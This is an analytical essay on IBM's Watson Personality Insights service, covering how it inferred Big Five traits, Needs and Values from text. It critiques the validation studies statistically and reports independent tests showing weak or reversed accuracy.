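Customers could submit plain text, a web page, or a structured file with a separate entry for each message and, optionally, its timestamp. The service read English, Spanish, Japanese, Arabic and Korean (IBM, 2018). It accepted up to 20 MB per request but analysed only the first 250 KB, about 40,000 English words.

The service returned scores for the Big Five traits, narrower facets of each trait, Needs, and Values. Customers could also request consumption preferences, each marked as unlikely (0), neutral (0.5) or likely (1).

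By default, the service reported each trait as a percentile. A score of 0.60 for openness meant that the text suggested its writer was more open than 59% of IBM's comparison population. Customers could also request the raw score, which ran from 0 to 1 and was not based on a comparison with other people. IBM warned that raw scores might in practice cover a much smaller range.

When given too little text, the service returned a warning that it needed at least 600 words, and preferably 1,200, for "statistically significant estimates". IBM said accuracy levelled off at about 3,000 words. *Inferring Personality from GitHub Communication Data* (Van Mil, 2020), a master's thesis that tested the service on software developers, also reports IBM's guidance that the service would not work with fewer than 100 words, and that its average error came within 3% of the best it could achieve at 600 words and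 within 2% at 1,200.

IBM marked every trait as meaningful for English, Spanish and Japanese, but flagged some traits in Arabic and Korean for which its models could not produce meaningful results.

### The word-list model

IBM's researchers based the first version of Personality Insights on personality dictionaries that other scientists had already created, according to WGBH's radio report *I Asked a Computer to Be My Life Coach* (2015).

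Such a model is simple. Van Mil rebuilt one from the correlations that Yarkoni had found between bloggers' traits and LIWC word categories. To score extraversion, he multiplied a person's use of each category by that category's correlation with extraversion, then added up the results. Suppose words about friends have a weight of 0.2 and negative emotion words a weight of −0.1. Someone who uses 1.5% of the former and 1% of the latter gets 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. Someone who uses 1% and 2% gets 0.2 − 0.2 = 0. (These numbers are invented.)

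The weights came from blogs, but customers could submit any kind of text. In *On the Stability of Online Language Features* (2015), IBM researcher Eben Haber compared tweets, emails from the energy company Enron, and the internal blogs, forums and wikis of a large enterprise. Of LIWC's 68 categories, 54 differed in average use by more than 0.8 standard deviations across these sources. Swearing was 70 times as common on Twitter as in the business writing.

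The personality scores also differed between media. An openness score that was high for Twitter would have been low for wikis, while extraversion scores were higher on Twitter than on wikis. An employer who compared one applicant's tweets with another's wiki pages would mostly have been measuring the difference between Twitter and wikis. Haber concluded that each medium needs its own norms, and noted that IBM's earlier study had probably introduced error by applying a model built on blogs to tweets.

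Haber also measured how much text a stable score requires. He compared the score from all of a person's text with scores from smaller samples of it, measuring the difference in percentile points. The average difference fell below 10 points only at 4,000 to 5,000 words, and it took far more text to be 95% confident of a small difference for a given person. Consecutive tweets gave less stable scores than the same number of tweets picked at random, since people's subjects and moods persist for a while.

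Haber had no questionnaire scores, so these results concern only reliability. They also apply to the word-list model, whose successor may have needed less text. But IBM's later advice about 600 or 1,200 words concerned average error, not reliability.

### The 2013 test on IBM employees

IBM had compared its word-list scores with questionnaires before the service went on sale. For *KnowMe and ShareMe*, Gou, Zhou and Yang (2013) invited 1,325 colleagues who had written at least 200 tweets, and 256 completed the study. An experimental system, KnowMe, scored each person's latest 200 tweets. Participants also took the 50-item IPIP questionnaire, a 21-item test of values, and a 52-item test of needs that IBM had developed.

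Gou and colleagues report that the text scores correlated significantly with the test scores "for over 80.8%" of participants. This figure does not mean that the system worked for four people in five.

The correlations for individual traits ranged from 0.05 to 0.2. At a correlation of 0.2, the text and questionnaire scores fall on the same side of the median for 56 people in 100, and at 0.05 they do so for 52. With 256 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.12 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so the lowest correlations could easily be due to chance.

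Gou and colleagues then analysed all the traits of one type together, on the grounds that the traits correlate with one another. They used the RV coefficient, which measures whether people with similar text profiles also have similar questionnaire profiles. For each pair of people, multiply their standardised text scores on each trait and add up the products to get a. Do the same with their questionnaire scores to get b. Then

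RV = Σ ab / √(Σ a² × Σ b²)

where the sums run over all pairs. The result is 0 if the two sets of profiles are unrelated and 1 if they have the same structure.

The coefficient is a poor test of convergent validity because it does not depend on which trait each score is assigned to. If a program swapped its extraversion and neuroticism scores, each pair's sum would contain the same products in a different order, and RV would not change. Reversing everyone's extraversion score would not change it either, because the two minus signs in each extraversion product cancel.

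The larger problem is how Gou and colleagues selected people. They ranked participants by how closely their text scores matched their questionnaire scores. They then added people in order, starting with the best matches, and recalculated the coefficient and its p-value, the probability of a result at least that strong if the two sets of scores were unrelated. The coefficient fell and the p-value rose as they added worse matches. They reported the share of people included when the p-value reached 0.05.

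| Type of score | Share included at p = 0.05 | Number out of 224 |
|---|---|---|
| Big Five | 80.8% | 181 |
| Needs | 86.6% | 194 |
| Values | 98.21% | 220 |

The last column is a calculation. The percentages fit exactly if Gou and colleagues used the 224 people who had answered every question.

The p-value rose as the group grew and passed 0.05 before all participants were included, so none of the three types of score can have correlated significantly with its questionnaire across the full group. Values came closest, with a correlation that was still significant in a group four people smaller.

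Ranking people by agreement and then testing for agreement among the best matches will produce a positive result from almost any data. Suppose a program gives out random extraversion scores. Let x be a person's text score and y their questionnaire score, both standardised. With random scores, x + y and x − y are unrelated and equally spread out. Now keep the 80% of people for whom x and y are closest. The variance of x + y stays the same, but the variance of x − y falls to 44% of what it was. Among the people who remain, the correlation between x and y is

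(1 − 0.44) / (1 + 0.44) = 0.39

even though the true correlation is zero.

Selecting on five traits at once has a weaker effect on each. If the traits are unrelated and normally distributed, random scores would still show a correlation of about 0.14 on every trait among the best-matching 80% of people. A rough calculation on the same assumptions suggests that, in a group of 224, correlations from random scores would typically remain significant until about 85% of people were included. The 80.8% for the Big Five is therefore no better than random scores might have achieved. The trait-by-trait correlations are the informative result, and they are very low.

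Participants also rated how well each type of score in their own portraits matched their view of themselves, from 1 ("not at all") through 3 ("somewhat") to 5 ("perfect"). The averages were 3.4 for the Big Five, 3.39 for needs and 3.13 for values. Gou and colleagues take this as a sign that the portraits somewhat matched how users saw themselves.

These ratings are weak evidence because people readily accept vague or flattering descriptions of themselves as accurate, a tendency psychologists call the Barnum effect. A portrait that describes someone as fairly open and keen to connect with others would suit most people. Gou and colleagues could have tested for this effect by showing some participants a colleague's portrait labelled as their own, but they did not. If those portraits had also averaged about 3.4, the system's portraits would have contained nothing that participants recognized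 as specific to them.

Some participants explained why tweets might mislead. One used Twitter only for work, to maintain a professional image, and another used it to promote the company and tried to keep personal values out of it. No model could have inferred much about these people from tweets written to reveal so little.

### From word lists to word embeddings

In December 2016, IBM replaced the word lists in the English service with a model trained on Twitter users. *25 Tweets to Know You* (Arnoux, Xu and colleagues, 2017) describes the method. *Watson Personality Insights*, a page of links for the service's users, lists the paper as the science behind the product.

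The researchers, all from IBM, advertised on Twitter for people willing to share their tweets and take the 50-item IPIP questionnaire. Participants saw their results at the end, which gave them a reason to finish. The study used 1,323 people who had each written at least 200 tweets, with an average of 1,020. Most were young, with 23% under 18 and another 47% between 18 and 24.

Arnoux and colleagues first removed links, hashtags, numbers and punctuation from the tweets. They then looked up each remaining word in GloVe, a published set of word embeddings that other researchers had derived from two billion tweets. GloVe gives each word a list of 200 numbers, and words that appear in similar contexts get similar lists. For instance, the lists for "party" and "concert" might be similar to each other and very different from the list for "invoice".

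To describe a person, the program averages the lists for all the words that person wrote. The result is a single list of 200 numbers, compared with the 51,060 that Park and colleagues started from. The average reflects what people write about and the vocabulary they use but not word order, so "I love parties and hate silence" and "I hate parties and love silence" have the same average.

The last step is Gaussian process regression, with a separate model for each trait. It estimates a new person's score from the scores of the training users, giving more influence to those whose averages are similar:

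predicted score = average + Σ weight × (user's score − average)

With only one training user, the weight would be

similarity to the new person / (similarity of the user to themselves + noise)

where the noise term allows for the fact that people with identical vocabulary still differ in personality. Suppose the new person's similarity to that user is 0.8, the user's similarity to themselves is 1, and the noise is 3. The weight is 0.8/4 = 0.2. If the user scored 0.20 above average on extraversion, the model predicts that the new person is 0.04 above average. (These numbers are invented too.) With many users, the calculation also accounts for how similar they are to one another, so that ten near-identical users don't count as ten independent pieces of evidence.

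The more noise there is, the closer the predictions stay to the average. With the usual measures of similarity, they also return to the average for someone who writes unlike anyone in the training group. The model would have had little relevant data for an author of legal contracts.

IBM did not switch to embeddings for every language. *機械翻訳を利用した多言語文書の筆者の性格推定* (那須川, 上條 and colleagues, 2018), a paper from IBM's Tokyo laboratory, describes a Japanese model based on word categories, including grammatical particles that have no English equivalent.

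The service probably did not evolve with the text it received, although Van Mil describes it that way. IBM stated that it neither logged nor retained customers' requests, and an open-vocabulary model changes only when its developers retrain it.

### How well the new model matched questionnaires

Arnoux and colleagues used cross-validation, splitting the 1,323 users into ten groups and testing the model on each group in turn after training it on the other nine. They also trained two older methods on the same data, one using LIWC word categories and the other using the 2,000 most frequent words and short phrases. Both used ridge regression, as Park and colleagues had. The table gives the correlations with self-report.

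| Trait | Word categories | Words and phrases | Embeddings with Gaussian process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Extraversion | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| Agreeableness | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Neuroticism | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| Average | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.33 |

The new method was better on every trait, and both parts of it contributed. Embeddings with ridge regression and word categories with a Gaussian process each averaged about 0.27.

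The comparison put the words-and-phrases method at a disadvantage, because it was trained on only about 1,200 people. Schwartz and colleagues had reached 0.31 to 0.42 with the same general approach and a far larger training group. IBM came close to that level with about a fiftieth of the people, because GloVe had already learned from two billion tweets which words belong together. GloVe's features covered 92% of the words in the users' tweets, compared with 62% for LIWC.

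The ranking of traits by accuracy also differs from Facebook. Extraversion was among the easiest traits to infer from status updates (0.42) but the hardest to infer from tweets. Accuracy for neuroticism rose from 0.35 on Facebook to 0.42 on Twitter. Some of the difference may arise because tweets, unlike status updates, are public.

The "25 tweets" in the paper's title comes from a second experiment. Arnoux and colleagues kept the trained models but gave them only some of each test user's tweets, drawing 20 random samples of each size. With 25 tweets, or roughly 375 words at the paper's rate of 15 words per tweet, the new method did about as well as the older methods did with 200 tweets.

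The older methods averaged only about 0.25 even with all the tweets, so 25 tweets were enough to put roughly 58 people in 100 on the right side of the median, compared with 50 by chance. The samples also came from across each user's history, and Haber's results suggest that 25 consecutive tweets would have been less representative.

Hickman, Tay and Woo (2019), in *Validity Evidence for Off-the-Shelf Language-Based Personality Assessment Using Video Interviews*, report that IBM gave the same average correlation, 0.33, in its documentation for the English service. IBM did not include figures for individual traits in that documentation, so a customer who cared only about extraversion would have had to find the research paper to learn that the correlation for that trait was 0.25.

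Arnoux and colleagues compared the model's scores only with self-reports, not with friends' ratings or anything else outside the questionnaire. They did not publish correlations between the model's scores for different traits, so their results don't show whether the model could distinguish, for example, conscientiousness from agreeableness. Hickman and colleagues, among others, later ran some of these checks on interviews, essays and emails.

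### Why percentiles made the scores look more precise

When text contains little information about a trait, a good model predicts scores near the average. At a correlation of 0.33, well-calibrated predictions have a third of the spread of the questionnaire scores. This is probably why IBM warned that raw scores covered a small range.

Percentiles can make small differences look large. They rank people by their predicted scores, so somebody is always at the 5th percentile and somebody at the 95th, however close together the predictions are.

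A person whom the service places at the 90th percentile for extraversion is 1.28 standard deviations above average on a bell curve. With a correlation of 0.33, the best guess for their questionnaire score is 0.33 × 1.28 = 0.42 standard deviations above average, or about the 66th percentile. With the correlation of 0.25 that Arnoux and colleagues found for extraversion itself, it is the 63rd. IBM's percentile correctly showed where the person's text ranked, but most customers would have taken it to mean how extraverted the person was.

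### What an average error of 0.12 means

IBM's other accuracy figure was a mean absolute error (MAE) of 0.12 for the English service, on a scale from 0 to 1. 那須川 and colleagues give a range of about 0.09 to 0.12 across the five languages. Few people have scores near 0 or 1, so an error of 0.12 doesn't mean the service is "88% accurate", and the figure needs a baseline for comparison.

Arnoux and colleagues published enough to estimate one. The standard deviations of their users' questionnaire scores, on the same scale from 0 to 1, average 0.154 over the five traits. If scores follow a bell curve, the average distance from the mean is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times the standard deviation. Giving everyone the average score would therefore produce an error of

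0.154 × 0.80 = 0.12

If a model's predictions are well calibrated, the same formula gives its expected error from its correlation r. The spread of the errors is √(1 − r²) times the spread of the scores. The next table applies this to each trait.

| Trait | Standard deviation | Error if everyone gets the average | Expected error of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.12 | 0.096 | 0.089 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.15 | 0.120 | 0.113 |
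| Extraversion | 0.18 | 0.144 | 0.139 |
| Agreeableness | 0.13 | 0.104 | 0.099 |
| Neuroticism | 0.19 | 0.152 | 0.138 |
| Average | 0.154 | 0.123 | 0.116 |

The last two columns are calculations, not IBM's results. They assume that scores follow a bell curve, which is only roughly true (openness averaged 0.76, fairly near the top of the scale), and that the people behind IBM's published figure of 0.12 were about as varied as the 1,323 in the paper. The two groups may well have been largely the same people, since the correlation of 0.33 matches.

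On these assumptions, reading someone's tweets reduced the average error from 0.123 to 0.116, or by about 6%. Both figures round to 0.12. IBM's published error is consistent with its published correlation, but also with a service that returned the same profile for everyone.

The table also shows why MAE is a bad way to compare the model's accuracy across traits. The model ranked people most accurately on neuroticism, but its expected error is much larger for neuroticism than for agreeableness because people differ more in neuroticism.

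IBM's advice on word counts refers to an error within 3% of the best, which may be a larger gap than it sounds. If the 3% is a relative figure, it amounts to about 0.0035, around half of the model's whole advantage over giving everyone the average. The correlation would then drop from 0.33 to about 0.25.

Arnoux and colleagues also used MAE for their most realistic test, on 55 new users who had written 28 tweets on average. The new method's error was 25% smaller than that of the method based on words and phrases, and 11% smaller than that of the method based on word categories. They did not compare it with predicting the average score for everyone. If the new method's error was about 0.12 here too, the older methods' errors were about 0.16 and 0.135, and predicting the average would have been more accurate than either. The test may therefore show that the older methods predicted poorly from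 short texts, rather than that the new one inferred much from them.

那須川 and colleagues machine-translated tweets by 100 Japanese users into English, Spanish and Arabic. They scored each translation with IBM's model for that language, then translated it back into Japanese and scored it with the Japanese model. They left out neuroticism because the Arabic model didn't return it.

The two scores differed by 0.04 on average for Spanish and Arabic and by 0.08 for English, with a maximum of 0.11 for agreeableness in English. Translation caused some of this difference. For example, first-person pronouns were less than half as common after Japanese text was translated into another language and back. Still, a difference of 0.08 for nearly the same text is large when questionnaire scores differ from the mean by only 0.12 on average. A company could not safely have compared the raw scores of its staff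 in Tokyo with those of its staff in London.

### Retirement

IBM notified paying customers on 1 November 2020 that it would close the service, according to *性格分析APIの「Personality Insights」が提供終了になるので代替APIを探してみた* (2021), a Japanese developer's search for alternatives. IBM's *Class PersonalityInsightsV3* states that customers could not start using the service after 1 December 2020 and that IBM would delete all remaining instances on 1 December 2021. IBM offered no direct replacement. It pointed customers to Watson Natural Language Understanding, which extracts information such as keywords, sentiment and emotion from text but does not score personality.

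In *Watson PI Deprecated*, Jones (2020) asked on an IBM forum what would become of the service. Sean Sodha of IBM replied that it had been "a frozen service for several years" and that IBM had decided to retire it for that reason. He did not mention accuracy or ethics. If the model had stopped changing, independent researchers who tested the service in its last years probably all tested much the same system.

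In April 2021 a business customer in Bogotá complained in the thread that he had heard the news from a friend rather than from IBM. He had already moved to other services that he thought were better, and he recommended Humantic AI.

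## Needs and Values scores: what they were checked against

IBM's paper on its Twitter model tested only the Big Five, but the service also returned scores for five Values and twelve Needs. The construct validity of these scores is the extent to which they measure what their names suggest. IBM could rely on an established theory and questionnaire for Values, but had to write its own questionnaire for Needs.

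### Schwartz's values and their questionnaire

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz (not the Schwartz of the Facebook study) defines values as goals that guide people across many situations. His theory arranges ten values in a circle. Neighbouring values, such as power and achievement, have similar motives, while values on opposite sides tend to conflict. IBM reported five broader scores.

| IBM's score | Schwartz's values it combines |
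|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | universalism (the welfare of all people and nature), benevolence (the welfare of people close to oneself) |
| Self-enhancement | power, achievement |
| Conservation | conformity, tradition, security |
| Openness to change | stimulation, self-direction |
| Hedonism | hedonism |

Respondents to the Portrait Values Questionnaire read descriptions of other people and rate how similar they are to each one, from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me). *Understanding How Value Neurons Shape the Generation of Specified Values in LLMs* (2025) reprints items from the 40-item version, including "It is important to her to be rich." The short version has 21 items, three for universalism and two for each of the other values.

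The theory concerns priorities, so scorers subtract each person's average rating from their rating for each value. Someone who averages 4 overall and rates the benevolence items 5 gets a benevolence score of +1, while someone who rates everything 5 gets 0.

Two-item scales are unreliable. *Understanding Individuals' Personal Values from Social Media Word Use* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2014) found alphas between 0.27 and 0.78 for the ten values. Schwartz considers low alphas acceptable because the items for each value deliberately cover different goals. Chen and colleagues, three of whom worked at IBM, nevertheless switched to the five broader dimensions, whose alphas were all above 0.50. The broader dimensions lose some meaning, because a devout person who takes physical risks could get the same conservation score as a cautious atheist.

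### Values and word use

Chen and colleagues recruited 799 Reddit users who had each written at least 100 posts or comments, with an average of over 20,000 words per user. They compared the users' questionnaire scores with how often they used words in each LIWC category. Many of the links made sense. For example, users high in conservation wrote more about family and swore less, and users high in self-enhancement wrote more about work. But no category had a correlation stronger than 0.19 with any value.

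Combining the categories in a regression gave correlations of 0.35 to 0.41 with the questionnaire, about as high as the Facebook models' correlations for personality. However, Chen and colleagues do not mention testing the regression on people outside the training group. With roughly 50 categories and 799 people, even meaningless word counts should produce a correlation of about √(50/798), or 0.25, in that group.

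Chen and colleagues' other test did use held-out people. Given one user from the upper half on a value and one from the lower half, the best classifier ranked them correctly 56% to 61% of the time, depending on the value. If scores follow a bell curve, that corresponds to correlations of about 0.13 to 0.24. I would put more weight on these figures than on the regression, and they conclude that word use can't accurately classify an individual.

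Silva, Lo and Lim (2020) independently tested IBM's Values scores in *On Predicting Personal Values of Social Media Users using Community-Specific Language Features*. They collected Facebook posts from 125 undergraduates in Singapore, who also completed Schwartz's older 56-item survey. On the same ranking task, IBM's service was right 59% of the time for self-transcendence, 55% for conservation, 53% for openness to change, 48% for self-enhancement and 47% for hedonism.

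With so few people, a result must differ from 50% by about 10 percentage points to be statistically significant, and none of these does. The test found no evidence that the scores worked on these students, but it was too small to rule out the weak accuracy that Chen and colleagues found on Reddit. The students often wrote in Singlish, an English-based creole that IBM's model was probably not trained on. Silva and colleagues got 72% to 87% from a model adapted to Singlish that also used profile information. Those figures are probably too high, because the researchers chose the number of word categories by trying several on the same 125 people.

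IBM's documentation, quoted in the 2018 blog post *Mark Zuckerberg personality insights*, described Schwartz's values as "validated in more than twenty countries". That validation supports the theory and its questionnaires, but it does not show that a program can recover someone's answers from their tweets.

### Values in a passage and values of its author

Chen and colleagues distinguish the values readers see in a text from the values its author holds. A eulogy, for example, may praise tradition because the family asked for it. A reader or a language model could correctly identify tradition as the main value in the text and still be wrong about the writer. This distinction has become more important as language models have become better at interpreting text.

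*Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics* (2024) uses language models to measure values from text. Its scores mostly correlated positively with scores from a dictionary of value words for the same value and negatively for opposed values, but the correlations were "not strong". Because both methods use text, their agreement is better evidence about the values expressed in the text than about what the writers would say of themselves. *Value Portrait* (2025) describes the usual standard for new questionnaire items, in which many people answer both the new items and an established questionnaire, and researchers check the correlations. A text method meant to measure writers' values needs the same kind of check.

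Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, made that comparison on a small scale. Twenty people in their twenties chatted with a companion bot for up to several weeks, sending about 159 messages each on average. A language model then used the chats to predict each person's answers to Schwartz's 57-item questionnaire. Its predictions agreed moderately with the participants' own answers at the level of broad values, but overestimated self-direction and underestimated tradition. One plausible reason is that people often discuss personal choices in casual conversation but rarely mention customs they take for granted.

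In a blind comparison, 15 of the 20 participants preferred the values chart based on their own questionnaire answers to the one the model had inferred. Yet 13 were convinced by the end of the study that AI can understand human values, so at least eight were convinced even though they thought the questionnaire described them better.

Schwartz's questionnaire may not be the best measure of values, however. In *Values in Words*, Boyd and colleagues (2015) collected language, questionnaire answers and information on behaviour from 767 people, and found that free-response text predicted behaviour better than the questionnaires did. They concluded that self-reports give an inadequate picture of people's values. If so, a low correlation with Schwartz's questionnaire is somewhat weaker evidence against a text score. But the study used text that people wrote in answer to researchers' questions, not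 tweets or emails.

### Where the twelve Needs came from

The Needs model comes from market research. In *Brands Laid Bare* (2005), Kevin Ford describes twelve needs that products can satisfy. Market researchers ask consumers to rate or compare products, then use statistics to place similar products near each other on a map. Ford observed that these maps often match lists of universal human needs, such as Abraham Maslow's hierarchy.

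Such maps show how consumers see differences between products, but not whether consumers themselves differ along the same twelve dimensions. People might agree that one car offers excitement and another stability without dividing neatly into those who want excitement and those who want stability.

No standard questionnaire existed for these needs, so Yang and Li wrote one at IBM, described in *Identifying User Needs from Social Media* (2013). They drafted ten statements for each need, such as "I crave refinement in life" for the need called "ideal", which respondents rated from 0 to 4. They tested the statements in three rounds on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They dropped statements that nearly everyone rated high or nearly everyone rated low, and aimed for correlations of 0.15 to 0.5 between statements about the same need. The finished survey had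 55 questions, four or five per need, and 2,587 people completed it properly.

The correlation range gives a rough idea of the scales' reliability. For k items with an average correlation of r, alpha is approximately

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With four items and an average correlation of 0.3, Cronbach's alpha is 1.2/1.9, or 0.63. If the average correlation were 0.5, the top of the range, alpha would be 0.80. Yang and Li did not publish the alphas.

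Respondents also described three things they most wanted to get or do, and explained why, in about 103 words on average. Yang and Li used these answers to train a regression that kept only the most useful words and weighted each one. For example, "family" raised the closeness score, and "handmade" unexpectedly lowered it. A second version used only words from sentences containing "need", "want" or "wish". The table shows how well each version matched the survey in cross-validation.

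| Need | What it covers | All words | Words from "want" sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | order, routine, predictability | 0.09 | no model |
| Practicality | skill, efficiency, physical experience | 0.24 | no model |
| Challenge | achievement, victory, status | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| Self-expression | asserting strength and independence | no model | 0.15 |
| Excitement | fun, energy, upbeat emotion | 0.48 | 0.44 |
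| Curiosity | discovering and learning | no model | no model |
| Liberty | freedom from constraint, new possibilities | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| Ideal | refined style, principles or spirituality | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Harmony | respect for other people's views and feelings | 0.20 | no model |
| Love | social contact | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Closeness | nurturing, belonging | 0.32 | 0.17 |
| Stability | security, reliability | no model | no model |

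"No model" means that the procedure found no words worth keeping. Neither version produced a model for curiosity or stability. The model for excitement did best, about as well as the best Facebook models, but the participants had just been asked to write about what they wanted, and most tweets are about something else.

Gou and colleagues tested needs scores on IBM employees and found correlations of at most 0.2. Those scores came from a later dictionary, built from the survey answers and writing of more than 5,000 workers. Gou and colleagues reported six needs, although Yang and Li had already started from all twelve and the commercial service returned twelve.

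### What agreement with IBM's own survey could show

IBM wrote the survey, built the dictionary using data from people who took it, and then checked the dictionary against that survey. Even high correlations would have shown only that the dictionary could predict answers to IBM's questions.

A correlation of 0.20 for harmony does not show that a need for harmony exists as a distinct, lasting trait. If IBM had written four statements about a "need for pets", a dictionary trained on the answers would give high weights to "dog" and "cat" and would probably predict new people's answers fairly well, but this would not show that the need for pets is a basic human motive. This is less of a problem for the Values scores, since Schwartz developed his questionnaire independently and other researchers have tested it widely.

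Yang and Li did not report a factor analysis of the survey, which could have shown whether the statements fall into twelve groups. They acknowledged that the survey needed more work to establish its reliability and validity. They also noted that the needs were not fully independent. For example, the word "love" raised the scores for love, closeness and ideal.

They also did not test whether people get similar scores a few weeks apart. They argued that retesting was less practical because needs change with circumstances, and the survey was meant to capture a person's current state. That is reasonable for someone who wants a new car this month, but it means that a score based on years of tweets has no clear meaning, and a marketer would need to know how quickly it goes out of date. Yang and Li also call the same needs "fundamental intrinsic properties" of individuals, which implies that needs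 are more stable than a current state.

The needs would also have to differ from the Big Five. By their descriptions, excitement resembles extraversion, curiosity resembles openness, structure resembles conscientiousness and harmony resembles agreeableness. Yang, Pan and colleagues (2015) could have checked this in *Using Personal Traits For Brand Preference Prediction*, because 1,017 people completed questionnaires on needs, values and the Big Five. They used the answers to predict brand preferences but did not report how the needs correlated with the Big Five.

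There appears to be no published independent test of IBM's Needs scores, but marketers used them. *How is the Personality tab calculated?*, a user guide from Audiense, which provided IBM's scores to its clients, recommends the Needs scores for learning what customers prefer but gives no accuracy figures.

### Predicting what people buy

For a marketing tool, a link to purchases might matter more than a clear factor structure. Yang and Li looked for such a link for two needs, closeness and ideal. For each need, they found 100 Twitter users whose tweets mentioned a matching product, such as home decorations for closeness or organic food for ideal, and mixed them with 900 other users. They then ranked all 1,000 by their inferred score for that need.

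Their measure, the lift index, is the average of weights assigned to the buyers. A buyer ranked in the top tenth gets a weight of 1, one in the next tenth gets 0.9, and so on down to 0.1. Yang and Li say a random ranking would score 50%, but under their formula it would score 55%, the average of the ten weights. Chance would typically move the result by about 3 points.

The models based on all words scored 59% for both closeness and ideal, which could easily be due to chance. Those based on "want" sentences scored about 62% for closeness and 71% for ideal, and adding synonyms raised the ideal score to 75%. These results are the best evidence for the Needs scores.

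They have a serious weakness, however. Yang and Li selected the buyers because they had tweeted about products, and the tweets they scored came from a period that included those purchases, so the models may partly have picked out people who tweet about shopping. Yang and Li could easily have checked this by ranking the closeness buyers by their scores for the need "ideal". If that had worked equally well, the two scores would not have been measuring separate needs.

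The 2015 brand study was a broader test in which people rated 22 brands, including BMW, Pepsi and Target. A model using questionnaire scores for personality, values and needs had an average AUC of 0.556 (0.5 is chance) for telling apart people who liked, disliked or felt neutral about a brand. With traits inferred from the tweets of a different group, the average was 0.528. Yang and colleagues conclude that inferred traits are good proxies for questionnaire scores, but both sets predicted so little that their similar results are almost no evidence of whether the two agree. The study also didn't test needs separately, and people who like a brand don't necessarily buy it.

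IBM derived its consumption preferences from the results of the personality analysis rather than directly from the text, so any errors in the traits carried over. The 2018 blog post lists 42 of these preferences, on subjects such as gym membership, credit cards and horror films. From one short Facebook post by Mark Zuckerberg, the service predicted that he was likely to enjoy Latin music and war films, though the blogger notes that the sample was far too short for an accurate analysis.

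A longer sample would not have solved the problem. If a text score correlates 0.33 with a trait, and the trait correlates 0.20 (an invented figure) with liking war films, the text score will correlate only about 0.33 × 0.20 = 0.07 with liking war films, unless the text contains other clues. *Understanding purchase behavior through personality driven traces*, by IBM researchers, adds another step by matching the preferences to product descriptions with similar meanings. It includes a case study on real purchases, but a successful recommendation would not show that the underlying trait scores were right. For many products, it would be simpler to ask customers what they like or look at what they have already bought.

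## Personality Insights on recorded answers and student essays

IBM built and tested its service on tweets, but customers could send it any text. Employers were already buying software that scored applicants' personalities from video interviews, so it mattered whether a model trained on tweets would also work on transcribed speech. Hickman and colleagues tested this in 2019. To their knowledge, nobody had yet compared language-based scores from a video interview with both self-reports and observers' ratings.

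### Three minutes on camera

Hickman and colleagues paid 180 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk $2 each to record a two- to four-minute video about something personal, such as a childhood memory, their dreams or an opinion they felt strongly about, and asked them not to hold back their feelings. They excluded two people who read text aloud from a website and one whose video had no sound, which left 177. The average video lasted 3 minutes 10 seconds.

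Google's speech-to-text service transcribed the recordings, and IBM's service returned scores for 166 of the 177 transcripts. The other 11 were probably too short, since the service needed at least 100 words and the shortest video lasted 30 seconds.

The participants also rated themselves on 60 items, 50 from the IPIP questionnaire that IBM had used to train its model and 10 from the Ten-Item Personality Inventory. The self-reports were reliable, with an average alpha of 0.88.

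Three doctoral students in industrial-organisational psychology practised together on sample videos, then watched the rest separately and rated each person on the ten short items. Hickman and colleagues averaged the three ratings, whose reliability ranged from 0.66 for neuroticism to 0.80 for conscientiousness. Employers are particularly interested in observers' ratings because earlier research found that ratings by co-workers, friends and family had about twice the validity of self-reports. However, these observers were strangers who had seen each person for only three minutes.

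| Trait | IBM and self-report | IBM and observers | Observers and self-report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Openness | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Agreeableness | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Neuroticism | −0.20 | −0.41 | 0.31 |

With 166 people, a correlation has to exceed about 0.15 to be statistically significant. IBM's agreeableness score correlated above that level with both self-reports and observers' ratings, and its openness score did so with self-reports only. Even at the highest of these correlations, 0.20, only 56 people in 100 fall on the same side of the median on both measures. The scores for extraversion and for conscientiousness, the trait employers usually care about most, were no better than random numbers.

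### The neuroticism score ran backwards

People who described themselves as anxious tended to get lower neuroticism scores from IBM, and people who seemed anxious to the observers tended to get much lower ones. At a correlation of −0.41, IBM and the observers put only 37 people in 100 on the same side of the median, compared with the 50 expected by chance. A call centre that rejected applicants with high scores would have turned away more people who seemed calm than people who seemed anxious.

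A correlation of −0.41 among 166 people is far beyond what chance would produce, and other results are consistent with it. IBM's neuroticism score rose with its conscientiousness (0.70) and extraversion (0.54) scores. In the questionnaire, as in most personality research, neuroticism fell as those traits rose (−0.51 and −0.32). IBM's service also scored men as more neurotic than women, whereas women scored higher in the participants' self-ratings.

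All of these oddities would disappear if a high score meant calm instead of anxious. Hickman and colleagues suspected a misreading and checked IBM's documentation repeatedly. But the documentation equated the trait with neuroticism, and high scores on the trait's facets all meant more stress, anger or depression.

They then asked IBM for the correlations between traits in its own validation studies, which would have shown whether the problem was general. IBM would not provide them, but replied that neuroticism scores sometimes did not relate to the other scores as expected and that it planned to correct this in an upcoming update. The following year an IBM employee described the service as frozen for several years, so it is doubtful that the update was ever released.

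Some correlations of this kind appeared later, as a by-product of research on anxiety. Psychogios, Gruda and Ojo (2023), in *Tweet you right back*, used IBM's scores for the tweets of 108 executives and 178 senior employees below them. Neuroticism and conscientiousness correlated negatively, as expected, at −0.94 among the executives and −0.93 among the other employees. The data came from Gruda, Ojo and Psychogios (2022), in *Don’t you tweet me badly*, who had combined IBM's six facet scores for each trait instead of using its overall trait score. The facet scores may therefore have been right and the overall neuroticism score reversed, or IBM may have fixed the fault in between, or the model may have gone wrong only on speech.

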